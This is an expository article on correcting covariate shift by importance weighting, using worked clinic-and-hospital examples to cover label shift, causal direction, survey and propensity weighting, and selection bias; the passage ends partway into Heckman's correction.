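# Covariate Shift Correction by Importance Weighting and the Overlap Assumption

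## What covariate shift is and how weighting corrects for it

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs differs between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it is used on, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable.) Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, give two typical cases: a hospital that uses a prediction rule developed on another hospital's patients, and an image classifier used in new surroundings and with new camera sensors.

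The standard correction is importance weighting. The analyst multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of its input's frequency in deployment to its frequency in the training data, then trains as usual. Cases that are rare in training but common in deployment therefore count for more. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and labels is the same in training and deployment, and that the training data contain every kind of case found in deployment. If either assumption fails, the weighted average loss estimates the wrong quantity.

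### Source, target and risk

A model f takes an input x, such as a patient's age and test results, and predicts a label y, such as whether the patient has a certain disease. The labelled training data come from the source distribution S, and the cases seen in deployment come from the target distribution T.

A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how bad a prediction is. For a classifier, the loss is usually 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one; for a numerical prediction, it is often the squared difference between prediction and truth. The risk of a model is its average loss over a whole distribution, so each model has a source risk and a target risk. With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate. Ordinary training looks for a model with low average loss on a sample from S, which is a sensible way to get a low source risk, but the model's users care about its target risk.

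By the product rule of probability, the chance of meeting input x together with label y is the chance of x times the chance of y given x:

S(x, y) = S(x) · S(y | x)  and  T(x, y) = T(x) · T(y | x)

Covariate shift means that S(x) and T(x) differ while S(y | x) = T(y | x) for every x. Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). A model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from recent smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban changes those habits across the population. Heavy smokers become rarer, so the distribution of x changes. The risk of a person with given habits does not depend on how many other people share them, so the distribution of y given x stays the same. Storkey leaves passive smoking out of the example. If the ban also cleaned the air around a light smoker,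 that person's risk would fall even if their habits did not change, and the example would no longer involve covariate shift alone.

### Three age groups

One small example illustrates all the methods. A clinic with mostly young patients trains a diagnostic model, and a hospital with mostly old patients wants to use it. The two populations differ only in their age mix. Within an age group, patients at the two places are alike in their other measurements and in how often they have the disease, so the model's error rate within each group is the same at both.

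| Age group | Source share | Target share | Weight (target ÷ source) | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 5% |
| 40 to 64 | 18% | 30% | 1.67 | 10% |
| 65 or over | 2% | 50% | 25 | 30% |

The overall error rate is 0.80 × 5% + 0.18 × 10% + 0.02 × 30% = 6.4% at the clinic and 0.20 × 5% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.50 × 30% = 19% at the hospital. The model and the disease are the same in both places, but a much larger share of the hospital's patients are ones on whom the model does badly. A test on held-out clinic patients, however large, would still have given 6.4%.

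The weights in the fourth column are the density ratio w(x) = T(x)/S(x), which is a ratio of shares here and would be a ratio of probability densities for a continuous input such as blood pressure. A patient aged 65 or over gets a weight of 25 because such patients are 25 times as common at the hospital as at the clinic.

### Why the weighted source average equals the target average

The target risk is the loss for every possible pair of input and label, multiplied by how often the target produces that pair, and added up:

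target risk = Σ T(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

The product rule splits the joint probability in two:

= Σ T(x) · T(y | x) · L(f(x), y)

Here the fixed label distribution comes in. Because T(y | x) = S(y | x), the source's label distribution can stand in for the target's:

= Σ T(x) · S(y | x) · L(f(x), y)

The next step replaces T(x) with S(x) · w(x), which is the same number as long as the division in w(x) = T(x)/S(x) is possible. This is where the argument needs overlap: S(x) has to be above zero wherever T(x) is. (Inputs that never occur in the target do no harm, since their weight is zero.) The result is

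= Σ S(x) · w(x) · S(y | x) · L(f(x), y)

and putting S(x) and S(y | x) back together gives

= Σ S(x, y) · w(x) · L(f(x), y)

The last line is the weight times the loss, averaged over the source. In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.18 × 1.67 × 10% + 0.02 × 25 × 30%, or 1% + 3% + 15%. The total is the hospital's 19%, computed from clinic patients alone.

The correction needs both assumptions, for different reasons. Without the fixed label distribution, the correct weight would be w(x) multiplied by T(y | x)/S(y | x), and nobody can compute the second factor without labels from the target. Without overlap, the sum leaves out part of the target population. If the clinic had seen no patients aged 65 or over, the weighted average would have been 4%, which is 15 percentage points too low, and nobody could have detected the error from the clinic's records alone.

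For continuous inputs, the steps are the same with integrals in place of sums. Zhang and colleagues state the identity for any function of x and y that has a finite average, provided the target is absolutely continuous with respect to the source, which is the formal term for overlap. So it also holds for quantities other than loss, such as the share of patients whom the model wrongly sends home. Applying the identity to the constant 1 shows that the weights average exactly 1 over the source, as they do here: 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.18 × 1.67 + 0.02 × 25 = 1.

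### From the identity to a training method

Importance-weighted risk minimization puts the identity to use in training. Given n labelled source examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the analyst chooses the model f that makes

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible. When the weights are exact, this quantity is an unbiased estimate of the target risk of any model fixed in advance: over many repeated samples it is right on average.

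This can change which model is chosen. Suppose the clinic has a second candidate with error rates of 8, 10 and 20% in the three groups. Its source error is 8.6%, higher than the first model's 6.4%, so ordinary training would reject it. But its target error is 14.6%, lower than the first model's 19%. Weighted training selects the second model, which is the right choice for the hospital.

The method needs labelled examples from the source and, unless the analyst already knows the weights, unlabelled inputs from the target to estimate them. Its main appeal is that it needs no labels from the target. A hospital, for example, knows its patients' ages long before it knows which of them turned out to be ill. *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of Sugiyama and Kawanabe's textbook on covariate shift (2012), classes the method as a kind of semi-supervised learning because it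 learns from labelled and unlabelled data together.

A weighted estimate that is right on average can still vary widely from sample to sample. Suppose a sample of 1,000 clinic patients matches the source proportions exactly, with groups of 800, 180 and 20. The 20 oldest patients each have a weight of 25, so together they carry half of the total weight. If the model misdiagnoses 7 of them instead of 6, its estimated source error rises from 6.4% to 6.5%, while its estimated target error rises from 19% to 21.5%. Each of these patients counts as much as 25 identical copies would, and those copies provide far less information than 25 different people. The effective sample size measures this loss as the number of unweighted examples that would give about the same precision.

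### Where the idea comes from

The identity is older than machine learning. Physicists were already using it around 1949, in random simulations called Monte Carlo methods, to study how particles pass through matter. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, discussed importance sampling as one of three ideas for getting the same accuracy from a smaller sample. The simulator draws cases from a distribution that often produces the events of interest, and weights each draw by the density ratio to correct the resulting bias.

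The same mathematics applies to covariate shift, but it is harder to use. In a simulation, the analyst knows both densities and chooses the source distribution to make the final estimate less noisy. An analyst working with a clinic's patient list can't choose who is on it and usually doesn't know the density of either the clinic's patients or the hospital's. The weights also tend to make the estimate noisier than an ordinary average over the same number of cases.

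The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira brought the weights into model fitting under the name "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The log-likelihood is the sum, over the data, of the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each observed label. Maximizing it is the same as minimizing a loss equal to minus that logarithm, so Shimodaira's weighted likelihood is importance-weighted risk minimization with that particular loss. Survey statisticians had been doing something very close to this for years, weighting each respondent by the inverse of the probability of being selected. In a comment printed in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' volume, Shimodaira recalls coining the term "covariate shift" for the paper's title, but claims little credit for the weights and considers the paper's main contribution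 to be a criterion for deciding how strongly to weight.

### A straight line through a curve

The case for weighting less than fully, or not at all, depends on whether the model is well-specified. A model class, the set of functions or distributions that a training method can choose from, is well-specified if it contains the true label distribution given the input, and misspecified otherwise. For example, the class of straight lines is misspecified for points that lie along a curve. No line is right everywhere, so the best line depends on where along the curve the points are.

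Kanamori and Shimodaira work through such a case in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' volume. The true relation is the cubic y = −x + x³ plus noise, and the model is a straight line. Source inputs are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and target inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. For normally distributed inputs, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the average slope of the curve, which here is the average of 3x² − 1. This average is 0.5 for the source and −0.73 for the target, so the best-fitting line slopes up for the source and down for the target, even though the curve is the same.

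Ordinary least squares on 100 source points gives a line of the first kind. Weighting brings the fit close to the second. The density ratio peaks at about 3.6 near x = −0.28 and drops to about 0.01 by x = 1, so the steeply climbing right-hand part of the curve barely affects the weighted fit. Because this was a simulation, Kanamori and Shimodaira could also draw 100 new points from the target and fit an unweighted line to them. This line nearly coincided with the weighted line from the source data.

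If the model is a cubic instead of a line, the true curve is among the candidates and has the lowest expected loss at every value of x. Multiplying the losses at different inputs by different positive numbers therefore cannot change which candidate has the lowest overall expected loss. With enough data, the weighted and unweighted fits converge to the same curve, and the weights only add noise. Shimodaira's paper shows that uniform weights are best in this case in large samples.

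Storkey concludes from pictures like this one that the gain from weighting is only computational. Weighting lets an analyst use a simple model by fitting it only to the region that matters, whereas a richer model would have fitted both regions and needed no weights. This seems correct for the line and the cubic. How much it matters in practice depends on whether the available data can support a rich enough model. Shimodaira accepts the principle but reports that well-fitting models with a modest number of parameters are hard to find outside very simple applications. Sugiyama and Kawanabe also expect models to be misspecified to some degree in practice, but they add that a hopelessly wrong model, such as a line fitted to a wildly fluctuating function, is not worth analysing with or without weights.

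### The order of the decisions

The derivation largely determines the order of an analyst's work. The analyst first considers whether the distribution of labels given inputs is the same in training and deployment, because weighting the inputs can't correct for a change in that relation. The next step is to consider how the training sample was selected, since the weights follow from the selection process if the analyst knows it or can model it. Either way, the training data must cover the deployment inputs. If they do, the analyst can estimate unknown weights from the two sets of inputs by using a classifier, matching averages, or fitting the ratio directly. The analyst can then measure how much the weights reduce precision and limit that loss. Whether to use the weights in training depends on whether the model is a parametric model, a kernel method or a neural network. Choosing among the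 fitted models and estimating their error in deployment require weights even if training did not. The same ratio can also be used before training to select text for a language model from a much larger collection.

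## Checking that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed

An analyst cannot test the assumption that T(y | x) = S(y | x) using only unlabelled target data. These data show how often each input occurs in the target, which is T(x), and any T(x) is compatible with any distribution of labels given the input. The same unlabelled records can therefore arise whether or not the assumption holds. To decide whether it does, the analyst needs either some target labels or an argument from how the data arise.

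### One positive rate, two explanations

Suppose a model predicts a disease from a single input, a test result. At the clinic that supplies the training data, 10% of patients have the disease. The test is positive for 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). Among 1,000 clinic patients, 80 ill and 90 healthy people test positive, so the positive rate is 17%. The probability of disease is 80/170, or 47%, after a positive result and 20/830, or 2.4%, after a negative one.

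At the hospital, 31% of patients test positive, but nobody has confirmed who is ill. If the clinic's label rule still holds, 47% of the positives and 2.4% of the negatives are ill, or about 16% of all patients. But the positive rate would also be 31% if 30% of patients were ill and the test's error rates were unchanged, because out of 1,000 patients, 240 of the 300 ill and 70 of the 700 healthy would test positive. In that case, 240 of the 310 positives, or 77%, would be ill. Testing more patients would give a more precise estimate of the positive rate but would not show which explanation is right.

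Knowledge of how the test works does favour one, because the disease causes the test result, so a rise in prevalence is enough to explain the hospital's figure. The clinic's label rule would still hold at the hospital only if prevalence rose to 16%, sensitivity rose to 90% and specificity fell to 80%, which would be a strange coincidence.

The likelier explanation is label shift, in which label frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from a cough. During an epidemic, a cough becomes much stronger evidence of pneumonia, even if the disease produces the same symptoms as before. They also state that adapting a model to an unlabelled target is impossible without some assumption about what stays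 the same.

### The weights that label shift calls for

Under label shift, the target distribution is T(x, y) = T(y) · S(x | y). Dividing it by the source distribution, S(x, y) = S(y) · S(x | y), gives the weight T(y)/S(y), which depends only on the label. In the example, this weight is 30/10 = 3 for ill patients and 70/90 = 0.78 for healthy ones. Under covariate shift, the weight depends on the test result instead, and is 31/17 = 1.82 for patients who test positive and 69/83 = 0.83 for those who test negative.

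An analyst who uses the wrong kind can end up with the wrong model. Take two candidates, one that follows the test result and one that calls every patient healthy:

| How the error rate is computed | Follow the test | Call everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic data, no weights | 11% | 10% |
| Clinic data, input weights | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| Clinic data, label weights | 13% | 30% |
| Truth at the hospital | 13% | 30% |

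With input weights, the analyst picks the model that misses every ill patient. More clinic data would not help. Ill and healthy patients who share a test result get the same weight, so the weighted probability of disease after a positive result stays at 47%, just under half.

*Learning under Target Shift* (Liu and Guo, 2026) derives an identity relating the two kinds of weight. Under label shift, the input weight at x is the average of the label weights over source cases with input x. For a positive test, this is 0.47 × 3 + 0.53 × 0.78 = 1.82. The averaging removes the difference between the weights for ill and healthy patients, which the correction depends on.

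The hospital's label frequencies are unknown, but if label shift holds, Lipton and colleagues can recover the weights from unlabelled target data and any classifier, including an inaccurate or biased one. Here the test can serve as the classifier. At the clinic, 8% of patients are ill and test positive, 9% are healthy and test positive, 2% are ill and test negative, and 81% are healthy and test negative. The weights a for ill and b for healthy patients must reproduce the hospital's test results:

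0.08a + 0.09b = 0.31  and  0.02a + 0.81b = 0.69

The solution is a = 3 and b = 0.78. The method requires that every target label occur in the source and that the equations have a single solution. The equations would not have a single solution if ill and healthy patients tested positive equally often.

Label shift is also partly testable without target labels. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source inputs by the estimated label weights and comparing them with the target inputs. A mismatch too large to be chance counts against label shift. A single yes-or-no test is too simple for this check, since two weights can fit two equations exactly. A match does not prove label shift, because the same inputs could still occur under a different label rule. Covariate shift has no equivalent check, because correct input weights make the two input distributions match regardless of what has happened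 to the labels.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) generalize the kind of reasoning used above for the test. They call prediction causal when the input causes the label, and anticausal when the label causes the input. They classify handwritten digit recognition as anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7.

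Their premise is that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how often each value of the cause occurs. Knowing one gives no information about the other, and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. They cite the splicing of genetic transcripts, where the basic machinery may be the same across species even though the genomes differ. In causal prediction, the mechanism is the label rule S(y | x), so a change in the inputs is no reason to expect the rule to change. When only the inputs change, the result is covariate shift. In anticausal prediction, the mechanism is S(x | y), and the label rule combines it with the label frequencies by Bayes' rule. A change in those frequencies then generally changes both the inputs and the label rule, as it did at the hospital.

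The premise allows mechanisms to change; it only denies that they change in step with their inputs. Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, accordingly separate four situations and propose an approach to each:

| Direction | What changes | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs cause label | Input distribution only | Weight by w(x) |
| Inputs cause label | Label rule, perhaps inputs too | Average the label rules of several sources |
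| Label causes inputs | Label frequencies only | Estimate the new frequencies and adjust for them |
| Label causes inputs | Inputs within each label, perhaps label frequencies too | Make further assumptions, such as that the target's inputs within each label are a mixture of those in several sources |

The independence premise also makes a prediction about semi-supervised learning in its usual form, where the extra unlabelled cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If inputs cause the label, the input distribution contains no information about the label rule, so the extra cases should not help. If the label causes the inputs, they may help, for instance because each label produces its own cluster of inputs. (The unlabelled target inputs in importance weighting have a different job, which is to show where the model needs to be accurate.)

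To test the prediction, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted data sets by causal direction and re-analysed other researchers' published results. On eight benchmark data sets, semi-supervised methods helped on most of the anticausal or confounded sets (where confounded means that input and label share an unobserved cause) but gave no significant gain on the one causal set. On 26 further data sets, self-training reduced error on several of the anticausal or confounded sets but not significantly on the three causal ones. In regression, using unlabelled data reduced error on all seven anticausal sets (p = 0.0156) but gave little improvement on the nine causal sets (p = 0.6523).

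This evidence is suggestive but limited. The classification results include only four causal data sets. A two-sided test of this kind gives the reported p-value of 0.0156 whenever seven out of seven results point the same way, and a high p-value on nine data sets does not establish that the effect is absent. Schölkopf and colleagues describe their sorting of the classification sets as subjective, and they grouped confounded sets with anticausal ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of causal direction. The evidence is also indirect, because it concerns what unlabelled inputs reveal within one population and does not show whether a label rule still holds in another.

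### Why a task's direction is hard to read

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, state that most machine learning tasks are anticausal, and Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf say the same of most classification problems. If they are right, covariate shift is a poor default assumption. But a task's causal direction depends on what its labels record. The label of a digit image comes before the image if it records what the writer intended, and after it if it records what an annotator saw. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, say that in computer vision people construct the labels from the images, so the label rule seldom changes unless the labelling is very noisy.

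This dispute matters less when the input almost determines the label. If the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 99.9%, the rise in prevalence from 10% to 30% would raise the probability of disease after a positive result only from 99.1% to 99.8%. A legible digit is more like this test than the first one, so the label rule would barely change on either view of the digit's direction.

Many tasks also have both causes and effects among their inputs. Suppose a model predicts a disease from a patient's age, which affects the risk, and the result of a test for the disease. If the hospital differs from the clinic only in its age mix, the risk at each age and the behaviour of the test are the same in both, and so is the probability of disease given age and test result. Covariate shift then holds even though the test result is an effect of the disease. If an outbreak raises the risk at every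 age, covariate shift fails for the same model. So the analyst has to work out which step of the process changed, and can't tell this from the direction of the task alone.

### Variables missing from the records

The relation between inputs and labels can change even when the disease and the test stay the same. Suppose the records omit smoking. Among patients with a given age and test result, 10% of non-smokers and 50% of smokers have the disease at both the clinic and the hospital, but smokers make up 20% of these patients at the clinic and 60% at the hospital. The disease rate for this recorded input is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% at the clinic and 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34% at the hospital.

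Weights based on age and test result are the same for all these patients, so the estimate stays at 18%. If both places recorded smoking, the weights could also use it, which would triple the smokers' share of this group and halve the non-smokers' share. The weighted rate would then be 0.2 × 3 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 10% = 34%, which is correct. Covariate shift is therefore an assumption about two populations and a particular list of inputs, and it can fail for a short list but hold for a longer one.

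The omitted variable may also affect the recorded inputs. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show in *When Shift Happens* that a change in the frequency of a hidden common cause can alter the input distribution, the label frequencies, the inputs within each label and the label rule together. Neither input weights nor label weights are correct in that case, although Lipton and colleagues think label shift may still be a good enough approximation in a finite sample. In one of Reddy and colleagues' simulations, the label rises with the input within every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes down. Adding an input informative about the hidden cause improved predictions in new environments.

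Models restricted to inputs that cause the label can do worse than models that use every available input. Reddy and colleagues cite a study by Nastl and Hardt that found this across 16 tabular data sets, both on the original population and after a shift. They suggest hidden common causes as the reason, since a non-causal input can stand in for a variable that nobody recorded. However, extra inputs make it harder for the source data to cover the target, which weighting requires.

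### How often the label rule changes

Researchers who have labels from both places can measure the change directly. Liu and colleagues did this with WhyShift, a benchmark built from US census records, taxi trips and traffic accidents. Most of the shifts are geographic, such as those that arise when a model is trained in one state and used in another. They examined 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Their introduction attributes 80% of these drops primarily to changes in the label rule. Their results section reports that such changes explain more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs.

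The attribution uses a shared distribution of inputs, with density proportional to S(x)T(x)/(S(x) + T(x)), which is high only where inputs are common in both populations. The calculation moves from source inputs to shared inputs while keeping source labels, then switches to target labels on the shared inputs, and finally moves to the target inputs. The change in loss at the second step measures the change in the label rule, while the changes at the other two steps measure the change in inputs.

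In the earlier example with three age groups, the model's error rate goes from 6.4% to 8.6%, stays at 8.6% when the labels switch to the hospital's, and then rises to 19%. The method correctly attributes the whole increase to the change in inputs. But suppose the hospital had a different label rule for patients aged 65 or over, which raised the model's error rate on them from 30% to 50%. The hospital's overall error rate would be 29%, with 10 points due to the changed rule. The middle step would show only 1.3 of those points, because the oldest group makes up less than 7% of the shared distribution. The method can thus understate a change in the rule where source data are scarce.

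Omitted variables seem to explain at least one of the large drops in WhyShift. A model trained on Californians to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and Liu and colleagues traced 89% of the loss to the label rule. When they added English proficiency to the inputs, the drop shrank to 2.1 points. Adding it brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so the missing variable depends on the target. By contrast, when they created a shift by changing the age mix within California, accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and they attributed none of the loss to the label rule.

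These figures do not measure how often the label rule changes in general. Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with large drops, and their data are economic and traffic records, where important variables are often missing. On several older benchmarks that compare demographic groups, they found that a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained for that group. They expected label-rule changes to be less of a problem for images and text, but did not test this. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised in 2025) extended the work to eight tabular data sets and 172 pairs, and changes in the label rule were still the most common kind of shift. An analyst with tabular data from different places should therefore not assume covariate shift without a specific reason.

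### Checks before weighting

The analyst can begin by writing down how each label was produced, which inputs preceded it and which followed it, and what differs between source and target. People who know both settings can often name unrecorded variables that matter and differ between them, such as the diagnostic standard or the language. If the analyst can obtain one of these variables, adding it to the inputs may restore the assumption.

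A small labelled sample from the target is more useful for this check than a large unlabelled one. The analyst compares label rates at the same inputs, or within narrow groups of inputs, because covariate shift alone can change the overall rates. In the smoking example, 100 hospital patients with the given age and test result would give a disease rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 34% from 18%. Detecting a change of 3 percentage points would take well over a thousand patients. The hospital must choose these patients without regard to whether they seem ill, or the selection will distort the comparison.

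With many inputs, the analyst can fit one model to source labels and another to target labels, weight both towards the inputs that source and target share, and look for regions where their predictions differ. Liu and colleagues used a shallow decision tree to find these regions. In the Puerto Rico case, the tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education, and adding 250 new labels from that region improved accuracy more than adding 250 from across the whole target. The DetectShift method in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) formally tests for changes in the inputs, the labels and both conditional distributions, and measures them on comparable scales.

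The remedy depends on the result. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, recommends importance weighting when inputs common to both populations have only changed in frequency, and new data or different inputs when the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Without target labels, the analyst can still calculate how much a change in that relation would affect the overall error rate. In the age example, half of the hospital's patients are 65 or over, so every 10 percentage points of unexpected error in that group would add 5 points to the overall error rate.

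## Weights from a known or modelled selection process

If the relation between inputs and labels is the same in the training and target data, the most direct way to obtain the weights is from the process that selected the training data. Often the labelled examples are members of the target population who had unequal chances of entering the training set. The selection probability is the chance that a member with input x enters it. An analyst who knows or can model this probability does not have to estimate either input density.

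### From selection probability to weight

Let T(x) be the input distribution in the target population. The source contains only the selected members, so Bayes' rule gives its input distribution as

S(x) = T(x) · P(selected | x) / P(selected)

Dividing T(x) by S(x) leaves

w(x) = P(selected) / P(selected | x)

A person with half the average chance of selection therefore gets a weight of 2. The formula requires selection to depend on x alone, so that among people with the same x, the ill and the healthy are equally likely to be selected. It also requires every x in the target to have a nonzero chance of selection, which is the overlap assumption.

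In the example with three age groups, suppose that the hospital serves 10,000 people and that the clinic's 1,000 patients come from among them:

| Age group | Population | Selection rate | Selected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| 40 to 64 | 3,000 | 6% | 180 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| 65 or over | 5,000 | 0.4% | 20 | 10/0.4 = 25 |

The overall selection rate is 10%, and dividing it by each group's rate gives the same weights as before.

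In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) note that the analyst needs selection probabilities only for inputs in the training set. The analyst can leave P(selected) out of the weights, because multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change which model has the lowest weighted loss.

### Surveys with known probabilities

Survey statisticians usually set the selection probabilities before they collect data. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, cite a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson for the standard estimator, which divides each sampled person's value by that person's selection probability and adds up the results. Someone with a selection probability of 0.4% counts as 250 people if selected and as nobody otherwise, so each member of the population counts once on average. If the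 model misdiagnoses 40, 18 and 6 of the clinic's patients in the three age groups, the estimated total is 40/0.4 + 18/0.06 + 6/0.004 = 1,900 errors among 10,000 people, or 19%.

This reasoning holds whatever the selection probabilities depend on, including the outcome, as long as the statistician knows them. *What Are We Weighting For?* (Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, 2013) gives an example from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a US survey that began in 1968 and oversampled low-income households. Without weights, the survey's estimate of the 1967 US poverty rate is 26%. Weighting each household by the inverse of its selection probability lowers the estimate to 12%, close to the official 13%.

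Among male household heads with the same schooling and potential work experience, weighting also raises black men's estimated earnings from 71% to 77% of white men's. Solon and colleagues think this is probably because the extra households came disproportionately from the rural and small-town South, which made the black men in the sample poorer than black men in the country as a whole.

### Adjusting to population totals

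Some people refuse to take part in surveys or never answer the phone, so the actual selection probabilities differ from the planned ones. Post-stratification estimates the actual probabilities from counts. The statistician divides the population into cells, such as age groups, and weights each respondent by their cell's population count divided by its sample count. The population counts often come from a census. For the clinic, the weights are 2,000/800 = 2.5, 3,000/180 = 16.7 and 5,000/20 = 250. These are ten times the earlier weights, so they lead to the same choice of model.

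Counts can even work better than the true selection probabilities. Suppose that by chance the clinic had seen 25 patients aged 65 or over instead of 20. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the true probability would give an estimated group size of 25 × 250 = 6,250, but the group has only 5,000 people. Post-stratification would give each patient a weight of 5,000 / 25 = 200, which produces the correct total.

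Raking can be used when a census table gives the number of people in each age group and the number of women, but not the number of women in each age group. The statistician scales the weights to match the age totals, then scales them to match the totals for men and women. The second step shifts the age totals slightly, so the statistician repeats both steps until both sets of totals match. Each person's final adjustment is an age factor multiplied by a sex factor. If older women were much harder to recruit than those two factors imply, raking would leave them underrepresented.

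### Propensity scores and missing labels

With many variables, most cells contain one person or nobody, which is too few to estimate selection probabilities by counting. The usual alternative is to fit a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts selection from all the variables. In medical and social research, this approach goes back to Rosenbaum and Rubin's 1983 paper on the propensity score, the probability that a person receives a treatment given their recorded characteristics. They showed that treated and untreated people with the same score have the same distribution of those characteristics, so a researcher can compare people on one number instead of dozens.

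Researchers see the outcome of a treatment only for people who received it, so estimating the average outcome if everyone had been treated is a covariate shift problem. The treated patients are the source and the whole population is the target. Researchers weight each treated patient by the inverse of the propensity score. This works if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how a patient would fare under it.

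Statisticians who work on missing data call the same assumption "missing at random", meaning that the chance that a label is missing depends only on what the records contain. Lang and colleagues describe missing data, treatment effects and covariate shift as problems with the same structure. They also note that inverse probability weights are sensitive to errors in the selection model and become unstable when some probabilities are very small. Doubly robust estimates reduce the sensitivity to those errors by adding a model of the outcome.

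### Selection bias in machine learning

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, brought these ideas to classifiers. She separates four cases by what selection depends on:

| Selection depends on | Term in missing-data research | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input nor label | Missing completely at random | Train as usual |
| Input only | Missing at random | Weight by P(selected)/P(selected given x) |
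| Label only | – | Correct the label frequencies |
| Input and label | Not missing at random | Find a further variable that controls selection, recorded for everyone |

Zadrozny considers selection on the input the most important case in practice, and proves that the weight in the second row gives the correct expected loss for any classifier and loss function. This case applies only if the inputs include every variable that affects selection. For example, a model that predicts a drug's side effects needs the variables doctors use to decide whom to treat, even if those variables don't influence the side effects.

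One demonstration of the correction used records of charity donors, whose average gift was 15.62. Each of 1,000 samples included low-income donors with probability 0.3 and high-income donors with probability 0.9. The plain average was consistently too high because richer donors gave more. The weighted average centred on 15.62, though it varied slightly more from sample to sample than the plain average did.

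Zadrozny also asked which learning methods a biased sample harms. Using census records, she made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people, and tested on an unbiased sample. For logistic regression, the gap in error between biased and unbiased training sets shrank as the sets grew. For a soft-margin support vector machine, the gap did not shrink. Naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each label, got worse as the biased training set grew. She argues that the mix of inputs does not matter to logistic regression in the long run because it models the label distribution given the input directly. This is true only if the model is well-specified, unlike the straight line fitted to the cubic. Testing on biased data gives a misleading error rate for every method, so Zadrozny argues that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting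 the training.

In practice analysts estimate the selection probabilities, and Cortes and colleagues bounded how much the estimation errors can change the target risk. They studied learners for which a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the loss on any example, such as support vector regression and kernel ridge regression. When the weights come from counts, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled records that share the rarest training input. It grows with the square of the largest inverse selection probability, because small probabilities magnify errors. Overestimating a rate of 40% by 0.1 percentage points barely changes its inverse of 2.5, but the same error on a rate of 0.4% lowers the inverse from 250 to 200.

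Cortes and colleagues then tested the count-based weights on nine regression data sets, using the leaves of a decision tree as cells. The weights reduced error on all nine. On California housing prices, normalized squared error fell from 0.395 to 0.375 with the count-based weights and to 0.360 with weights from the true selection probabilities. Kernel mean matching, which matches averages of input features, did worse than no weighting on four of the nine. These results probably overstate the benefit of weighting, because for each data set they tried ten random selection rules and reported the one for which the true weights helped most.

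### When selection depends on the outcome

Weights based on inputs fail when people with the same recorded input have different chances of selection and the difference is related to the outcome. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 people aged 65 or over are ill, and that illness makes them more likely to visit the clinic. The clinic sees 1% of the ill and 0.25% of the healthy, which is 10 people from each group. The age group's selection rate is still 0.4% and its weight is still 25. But half of the clinic's older patients are ill, compared with 20% of older people in the population. All 20 patients get the same weight, so the weighted disease rate in this group stays at 50%.

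If the clinic knew both selection rates, it could weight each ill patient by 10/1 = 10 and each healthy patient by 10/0.25 = 40. The weighted disease rate would be 100/500, or 20%. This is how the income survey could oversample poor households and still estimate the poverty rate. But usually nobody knows how the chance of selection varies with the outcome. Unlabelled records from the target do not help, because the age counts are the same whether or not illness affects attendance.

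### Heckman's correction

Heckman (1977), *Sample Bias As A Specification Error*, a working paper published as an article in 1979, shows how to correct for this kind of selection when the selection probabilities are unknown. The standard application is to women's wages, which researchers observe only for women who work. A woman who would earn more than her recorded characteristics suggest is also more likely to take a job, so working women are unrepresentative even after adjusting for those characteristics.

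The model has two equations:

selection: a woman works if z·γ + v > 0

outcome: her wage is x·β + u

Here x and z are recorded characteristics, β and γ are coefficients, and u and v are the combined effects of everything unrecorded. Heckman's method assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution, with v scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of u and ρ the correlation between u and v. The average wage among women who work, in the form given by *The Heckman Sample Selection Model*, is then

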